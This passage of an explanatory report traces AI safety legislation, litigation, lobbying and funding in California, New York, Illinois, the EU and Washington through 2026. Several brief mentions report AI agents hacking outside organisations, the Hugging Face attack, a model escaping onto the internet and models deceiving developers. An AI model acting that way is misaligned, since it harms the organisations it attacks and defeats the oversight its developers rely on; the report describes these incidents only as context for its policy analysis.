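The most ambitious of these bills was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Its sponsors included Encode, a group founded by young activists, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from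 releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the problem was urgent, but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could change with the technology.

Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers report accidents and disclose how they manage risks, and that the state protect whistleblowers.

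Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was by then halfway through the legislature. Its early version only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* recorded no timely opposition to the bill, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. In July, Wiener added disclosure requirements, drawing on the experts' report. An Assembly committee then added a requirement for outside audits despite the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

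The bill still included the audits on 20 August, the date of the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), but the amendments of 5 September removed them. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### SB 53 clause by clause

| Clause | Who had proposed it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
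| Published safety plan | SB 1047's backers and the governor's experts | Kept. Each large developer writes its own plan and must follow it |
| Report before each release | The governor's experts | Kept, but risk assessments of models in internal use became confidential |
| Incident reports | The governor's experts | Kept, with a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047's backers, then SB 53's sponsors | Narrowed from employees and contractors to employees whose work involves these risks |
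| Outside audits | SB 1047's backers, then an Assembly committee | Removed |
| Updating which companies the law covers | The governor's experts | Weakened. A state department can only make recommendations |
| Public computing cluster | SB 1047's backers | Kept as a plan |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | SB 1047's backers | Never part of SB 53 |
| Ban on local rules for frontier AI | No named proposer | Added in September |

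California makes it unusually easy to trace a bill to the groups behind it, because its bill analyses name outside sponsors. The Senate's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project under "source", which is good evidence that campaigners helped create the bill. The analysis also lists 48 supporters and eight opponents, but those counts are a poor guide to who influences the governor.

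Credit for particular clauses is harder to assign. In their letter of support, the Secure AI Project and its allies credited nearly everything in the bill to the governor's experts, and Encode AI (2025) presented July's amendments as the experts' recommendations. The sponsors had good reason to credit the experts, since Newsom had vetoed their last bill and would find it awkward to reject advice from people he had chosen himself. Yet safety plans, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster had all been in SB 1047 before the experts reported, and the experts had endorsed no bill. Newsom also took some credit in his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, where he presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

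Most likely, campaigners supplied the bill and the experts made it acceptable. Haas's theory of epistemic communities fits the experts' part, since Newsom followed their advice on fairly narrow questions such as how companies should report accidents. But he might never have convened them if the legislature hadn't passed SB 1047, so the bill probably had more influence than its veto suggests.

Some of the lost details matter more now than they did in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that late amendments had removed risk assessments of internal use from public disclosure and that the state would receive confidential summaries instead. Ten months later, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began with an unreleased model. The final law also counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate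 part of the definition covers some models that deceive their developers. The whistleblower clause covers employees' reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not to a newspaper.

The sponsors told legislators that these requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. The law still makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. The ease of doing so had been the weak point in efforts to hold AI developers accountable. A large developer that breaks its own published plan now faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and one that rewrites the plan must publish the new version with its reasons. The maximum penalty is tiny relative to what a large developer spends. In 2025, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 70 minutes.

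### What a paper trail can prove

Political scientists call this kind of work process tracing. They break a claim of influence into steps and look for evidence that each step happened.

Some evidence shows only that a claim could be true. If campaigners got audits into SB 53, they must have wanted audits before the committee added them in July 2025. They did, since SB 1047 had included audits, but other people wanted them too, so this proves little. Other evidence is stronger because it would hardly exist unless the claim were true. One example would be a campaigner's draft with peculiar wording that later appeared in the bill. The legislature's own note of who sponsored SB 53 comes close to this.

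The Senate's analysis also shows that a power was removed from the bill after supporters wrote their letter. In the letter, which the analysis includes, supporters praised a power for the attorney general to redefine which companies the law covers. The summary of the amended bill, a few pages earlier in the same document, has no such power.

Trade groups, which opposed the bill or wanted it amended, are the obvious suspects for this change and for the loss of the audits, but Newsom's office might have insisted on both without any prompting. A bill analysis lists only public positions, so it doesn't show who asked for the changes in private. The last stage moved quickly. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the week before. At the hearing on 11 September, the chair allowed each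 side two witnesses, with two minutes each (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025), so the testimony probably didn't decide much.

No document can show what would have happened without the campaigners. Wiener might have written a similar bill anyway, and Anthropic, which supported SB 53, might have found other allies. Comparing states helps a little, because campaigners made similar demands in several and got different results.

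### New York retreats and Illinois restores audits

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) reports that legislators refused to weaken the bill that much, and that after a stalemate the two sides agreed on a stronger version of her text. She signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

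New York dropped the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with AI-written articles. But the state kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's, and created an office to receive companies' reports. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

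Hochul used wording that campaigners had sponsored in California as a respectable way to weaken a stricter bill in New York. The resulting law was mostly a defeat for the campaigners compared with the bill that had passed in June, but a researcher who measured influence by matching text would find their language in it and count it as a success.

Illinois revived the audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the first state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes rules on the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The three state laws compare as follows.

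| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes, with anonymous internal reporting |

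In Illinois, auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company with undemanding standards could therefore pass easily, and the auditor would have no power to require stricter ones.

Audit requirements had failed twice in California before Illinois adopted them, so a demand can survive defeat. Pritzker signed the law before the Hugging Face attack and two months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, which rules out both as explanations. Campaigners' persistence and a change in the companies' positions are better explanations. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but it and Anthropic backed SB 315, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Perhaps campaigners had persuaded OpenAI, or perhaps it preferred a few similar state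 laws to many different ones. Advocates stood around Pritzker as he signed the law, but this is weak evidence of their influence because governors invite people to signings for many reasons.

Campaigners in California can also bypass the legislature with ballot measures. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes a proposed measure on children and AI, planned for November 2026, which combined strict rules that legislators or the governor had already rejected. OpenAI prepared a rival measure, then agreed in January 2026 to merge it with the original, which came from the children's group Common Sense Media. The prospect of a vote had led the company to negotiate, an example of what Keck and Sikkink call leverage politics.

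### Two kinds of campaigner in Brussels

The European Union began regulating AI before any of these states. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 concentrated on uses such as hiring and policing and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute argued early and publicly that the Act should cover them. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on such models with voluntary codes, but the final deal that December kept the duties and added stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". ChatGPT, which appeared after the institute first made its argument, would probably have led lawmakers to address general-purpose models anyway.

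Human rights groups got only part of what they wanted from the EU's AI Act. In November 2021 more than 100 organisations called for a full ban on facial recognition in public places and for compulsory assessments of how AI systems affect people's rights. The Act requires such assessments mainly from public bodies and some private firms, such as banks and insurers. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or find suspects in serious crimes.

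The same difference appeared in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, and Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that wrote it. The companies also had their own workshops with the drafters, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, complained of privileged access. An early draft required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The final version, published in July 2025, requires them to assess four risks: biological and other such weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers only have to consider whether other risks, including discrimination, apply to their models.

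This gives some support to the complaint that, inside an institution, talk of catastrophe can crowd out attention to bias. Experiments on newspaper readers couldn't test that. The code's drafters could reply that the Act deals with discrimination in its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules by up to 16 months, after pressure from industry and some governments.

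The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations in 2026, but legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### Washington and the city councils

Opponents of unregulated AI had their clearest success in Congress by blocking a law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Child safety groups, Republican governors and state attorneys general objected. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent congressional leaders several letters, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. On 29 June Senator Marsha Blackburn accepted a five-year ban with exceptions for protecting children and artists. Critics said the exceptions were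 too weak, and she withdrew her support the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The vote tally overstates the opposition to the ban, because the ban's supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. But Blackburn reversed her position within about a day, which is fairly good evidence that outside objections mattered. Campaigners don't deserve all the credit, since governors and attorneys general have powers of their own.

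The ban's supporters tried again that autumn to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the governors of New York and Illinois both signed their states' AI laws afterwards.

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after he had called the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing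 problems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the leaders of Microsoft and Palantir attended without signing.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", includes the outside audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53, but nobody can enforce it. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, so public alarm may well have sped it up. It also let the White House and the companies show that they were acting without new legislation. The text leaves room for later laws, since "it may make sense to codify these steps", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

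That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which could make a ban on superintelligence confusing to draft. A bill for such a ban from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is still in committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it. They could then reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

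City councils can act faster. Tucson's council voted unanimously in August 2025 against a large data centre project after residents raised concerns about water and electricity. That December, the council in Chandler, also in Arizona, rejected another, where residents had complained for years about the hum of existing data centres. Utility costs and noise drive most of these disputes, so the votes are poor evidence that warnings about superintelligence are working. The votes may not slow AI much either, since a developer can often build in another county.

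### Asking a judge for a freeze

In November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

The argument in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) goes roughly like this:

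1. California forbids unlawful business practices, and a practice can be unlawful because it breaks some other law.
2. Other laws forbid unauthorised access to computers, and also public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the health, safety or property of many people.
3. The companies' agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, and the companies can't reliably control them.
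4. The companies' own leaders warn that more capable systems could do far worse.
5. A court should therefore stop the practice before that happens.

*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. People could keep using existing products. Athrappully also reports the groups' response to the defence that an AI acted autonomously, which is that California law doesn't let a developer escape responsibility that way.

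The complaint is some of the clearest evidence that journalism reaches the courts. Its opening paragraph describes four incidents: an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a break-in at an Australian health database, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and agents bypassing a paywall on vote counts in Georgia. The footnotes for all four cite news reports, from the New York Times, the BBC, ABC News and Reuters. According to Common Dreams, the groups also rely on company staff who resigned in protest, including Robinson. None of this shows that the reporting was accurate, but without it the groups would have had much less to present to a judge.

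Before the groups sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers doubtful about such a case. One obstacle is standing, the right to bring a claim. Since 2004 a private plaintiff using California's unfair competition law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, and a future extinction has not yet caused any such loss. The groups answer that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That argument has some chance, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023, as long as the spending was separate from the cost of suing.

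The companies can also cite Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases in California. The legislature then passed SB 53, which requires disclosure instead. A judge may hesitate to order something stricter than the ban Newsom vetoed. The groups can reply that SB 53 didn't give anyone permission to hack computers, and that nuisance law applies to every industry. That reply is a strong argument for ordering better containment after past break-ins, but a weaker one for freezing all progress.

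The groups also cite evidence of future harm. They quote Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark is embarrassing, but it is hardly a measurement of risk. Their better evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write prospectuses carefully because investors can sue over mistakes in them.

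Even a sympathetic judge would have trouble deciding what counts as "more capable". A company might train a model that is better at writing code but worse at biology, or one that is cheaper but no better at anything. METR's time horizons wouldn't settle the question, since they are imprecise for any single model and measure only one kind of ability.

No court has ruled on the case, which is only weeks old. Some AI users in Florida and California are suing over the opposite conduct. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

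### Attorneys general

State attorneys general can sue without showing that they lost money. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, can enforce consumer protection law in the public interest. Campaigners therefore have good reason to bring evidence to such officials, even if the campaigners could sue on their own.

Uthmeier's suit was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. After he asked in September for outside oversight of new models, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable ones, the Hindustan Times reported. The pause also followed a model's escape onto the internet, so the suit may not have caused it. OpenAI resumed training in October, before any ruling on the request.

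In October eight more states sued OpenAI over similar harms. They also want the company barred from developing AI that can improve itself unless it can ensure that such models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues had proposed using anger about children to win rules against catastrophe, and these suits raise both concerns. But the attorneys general could equally have taken the idea from Amodei's September essay, which also discussed self-improving AI.

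California's own suit, filed on 16 November, directly addressed the Hugging Face attack. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. Voluntary commitments such as the White House accord could support similar claims, since a company that breaks a public promise may have misled its customers. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That argument may help OpenAI, but it could also help the nonprofits that are suing five developers at once.

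California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. How much that adds up to depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of the 80 reported losses of control once for each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted one misleading safety claim for each of a million Californians, the same formula would give $5 billion. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. At the low end, only the court order would have much effect.

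Campaigners can also influence an attorney general without a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) reported that in April 2025 more than 50 organisations, led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. They feared that a charity's assets would end up with investors. The following month OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

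Companies rarely name outside groups when they explain a decision, so Taylor's statement is better evidence of those groups' influence than the order of events alone. But he mentioned the attorneys general in the same sentence, and only they could have blocked the plan. The petitioners also didn't get the halt they had asked for. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October, which left the nonprofit in control and holding about a quarter of the shares. Bonta chose not to oppose it.

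## Who pays, and who campaigns against

OpenAI's restructuring also led to a dispute over who funds the company's critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped lead the petition to California's attorney general. Public grant databases, lobbying disclosures and election filings show some of the critics' funding and some of what AI companies and their investors spend. A handful of rich people provide much of the money on each side, and several of them have owned shares in AI companies.

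### The donors behind the warnings

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest donor to work on extreme risks from AI. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose grants in 2025 add up to about $566 million. Coefficient gave $409 million of that, or 72%. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with 54% from Coefficient.

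Both totals are rough, because some funders give to one another and Coefficient's planned $1 billion for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks. The money is also more concentrated than the list suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its own entry, but Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided the rest.

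| Funder | Main source of money | Examples of what it has funded |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Facebook shares | Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, the news site Transformer, the YouTube channel Rational Animations |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer and runs journalism fellowships |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 115 grants in 2026, most of them to reduce existential risk from AI |
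| Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021 | Its own campaigns and the AI Safety Index |
| Ford, MacArthur and similar foundations | Older fortunes, such as cars and insurance | DAIR |

Some of this money depends on the companies that the grantees study. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and relies on a large grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic now has. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't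 sell most of their shares until spring, so little of this money has arrived.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder on Manifund's list in 2026, with an expected $250 million. It hadn't published its AI grants by 1 November, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any supported the company's critics.

Groups that work on immediate harms mostly have other donors and less money. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people better. That averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

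### What European groups say they lack

The European AI & Society Fund helped organise interviews, roundtables and a survey to find out whether European civil society groups could challenge the industry's account of AI. The groups wanted to, but said they lacked money and staff trained in communications. Short grants made this worse, because donors wanted measurable results quickly but public beliefs take years to change.

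They said their greatest obstacle was the lack of a shared alternative. They had spent so much time criticising AI that they hadn't agreed on what they wanted instead, and they thought this left people fatalistic. Even if they had more money for press officers, they would still need to decide what those officers should say.

The fund raises money for these groups, so it has a reason to emphasise how little money they have. Still, the sums are small. Its new programme for such work has €2 million to cover data centres, jobs and young people's lives, and 18 partners have pledged €10 million to the fund as a whole.

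### Lobbyists and super PACs

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). The companies' filings total only $5.79 million, because Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two. Google alone regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

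Lobbying totals don't show what a company is lobbying for. Anthropic supports stricter rules than OpenAI does. It also spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026, $3.53 million to OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Both companies also lobby on subjects that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as copyright and who pays for data centres' electricity.

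Election money is easier to sort into sides. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million in donations to the network. About 93% came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the network.

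Public First, founded by former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports candidates who favour regulation. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the group wants to keep state laws and protect whistleblowers. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and most of the other donors are unknown.

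Smaller networks joined in on both sides. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta started its own super PAC, partly to fight state rules. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

| Money | 2025 | 2026 | Why the figures aren't comparable |
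|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by the 13 funders | $566 million | $1.85 billion expected | Much of it pays for research and training, and some of it counts twice |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, third quarter only | $4.7 million | $7.5 million | Covers many subjects besides safety |
| Donations to Leading the Future in election filings | $51 million | About $30 million | Leaves out its nonprofit arm |
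| Public First's midterm spending | Almost none | $63 million | The group's own figure, well above what filings showed in October |

The first two rows don't show that safety donors vastly outspend the industry, because a grant to a university laboratory isn't lobbying, and the lobbying row leaves out advertising, lobbying in state capitals and most technology companies. Public First's $63 million also contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an advocacy group for AI safeguards and told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation.

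Groups also announce more money than their filings show. Leading the Future told reporters it ended 2025 with $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $49.6 million in its committees' filings. Money in the network's nonprofit arm could explain the gap, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

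### How the funded candidates did

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), but he lost in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, told both sides' backers, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

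Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won, with two races uncalled, when NDTV Profit published *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These win rates, 85% and 59%, are poor measures of influence because Leading the Future often supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

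When Leading the Future did take a risk, it suffered one of its worst defeats. It and an allied committee spent about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Some of its winners may also disappoint it. Byron Donalds, whom it helped with more than $2 million in the race for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

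Voters often couldn't tell that AI money was involved. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's committees praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that such advertisements usually avoid mentioning AI. A win after such a campaign is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of regulation.

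The Democrats' success doesn't prove that AI decided the election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe the result in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's donors, but they also mention that the national political climate was strongly unfavourable to Republicans. Candidates who won in Texas and Ohio after campaigning against data centres might have won without the issue.

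### Money in newsrooms

Donors who worry about AI pay for some of the journalism about it. The Tarbell Center supports reporters at established outlets and says its donors have no control over what those reporters write. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the site's main funder and repeats such disclosures wherever a donor comes up, so readers can tell where to look for bias.

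AI companies pay news organisations too, mostly to license their articles for training models or answering users' questions. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The Associated Press, the Financial Times, The Atlantic and Vox Media have also signed with OpenAI, which in 2025 funded Axios's expansion into four more cities.

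These deals haven't stopped critical reporting. The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay on OpenAI's safety culture more than two years after its deal, and Axios reported insiders' fears about unreleased models. But editors could still have quietly dropped smaller stories. Some publishers have an interest in critical coverage. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023, and it published both the Raine story and the account of ignored security warnings. To test whether deals affect coverage, researchers could track each outlet's coverage before and after its deal and compare it with coverage at outlets that never signed one.

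### Did a few donors manufacture the concern?

Critics of the donors object first to how many kinds of work they fund. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Such a fellow might read a Transformer article about research by Redwood, and the same donor would have funded the fellow, the publication and the researchers. The three would not be independent sources, even if all of them were right.

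In a widely shared complaint on X, Bass (2026) alleged that Anthropic's rising value pays for an "AI Doom Machine" that promotes Anthropic, and that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The payroll claim is misleading. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and about $17 million in funding it announced in 2024 came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. The link through Anthropic shares is more substantial. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and that he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can no longer profit personally in the ordinary way, but their grantees' budgets could still depend on Anthropic's share price.

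Americans' concern about AI has not grown with donors' spending, which suggests that donors didn't manufacture it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million in total by 2023. Open Philanthropy gave more than that in 2025 alone, yet Pew found Americans no more concerned about AI in June 2026 than in summer 2023. This isn't conclusive, since most of the grants didn't pay for public campaigns and concern might have fallen without them. But people also worry more about jobs and hacking than about extinction, the donors' main subject, which is hard to explain if the donors created the worry.

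Donors probably have more influence over which remedies get serious attention. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. He has argued for safety measures that don't slow companies down. A donor who sincerely agrees with him would fund evaluators before protesters, without telling anyone to lie. Tallinn is a partial exception. He was an early investor in Anthropic, but his priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

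### Do companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets a regulator to serve it instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The suspicion has a reasonable basis. In 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models, and a rich company can get a licence more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic has since funded Public First Action while its executives have warned of disaster.

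The laws that Anthropic supported fit the charge less well. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic and spare start-ups. Altman later changed his mind about licences, and in 2025 he agreed with a senator that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Companies can also capture a government by persuading it to adopt weak rules. Brockman and OpenAI's investors paid for a campaign to override state laws, and overriding them would help OpenAI whether or not anyone is afraid of AI.

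The economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported the ban because it brought them customers. The bootleggers' profits didn't mean that the Baptists were insincere or that the ban was wrong. An AI slowdown could work the same way. If it applied to every company equally, today's leaders would keep their lead and so benefit, even if the danger were real. If it applied only to the leaders, rivals could catch up, and Sacks's charge would make little sense. It therefore helps to check which companies a proposed rule would bind.

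### Subpoenas and attack advertising

OpenAI sent the 2025 subpoenas as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop its restructuring. It suspected that he was funding its critics. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups subpoenaed, $10 million in 2015, and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case.

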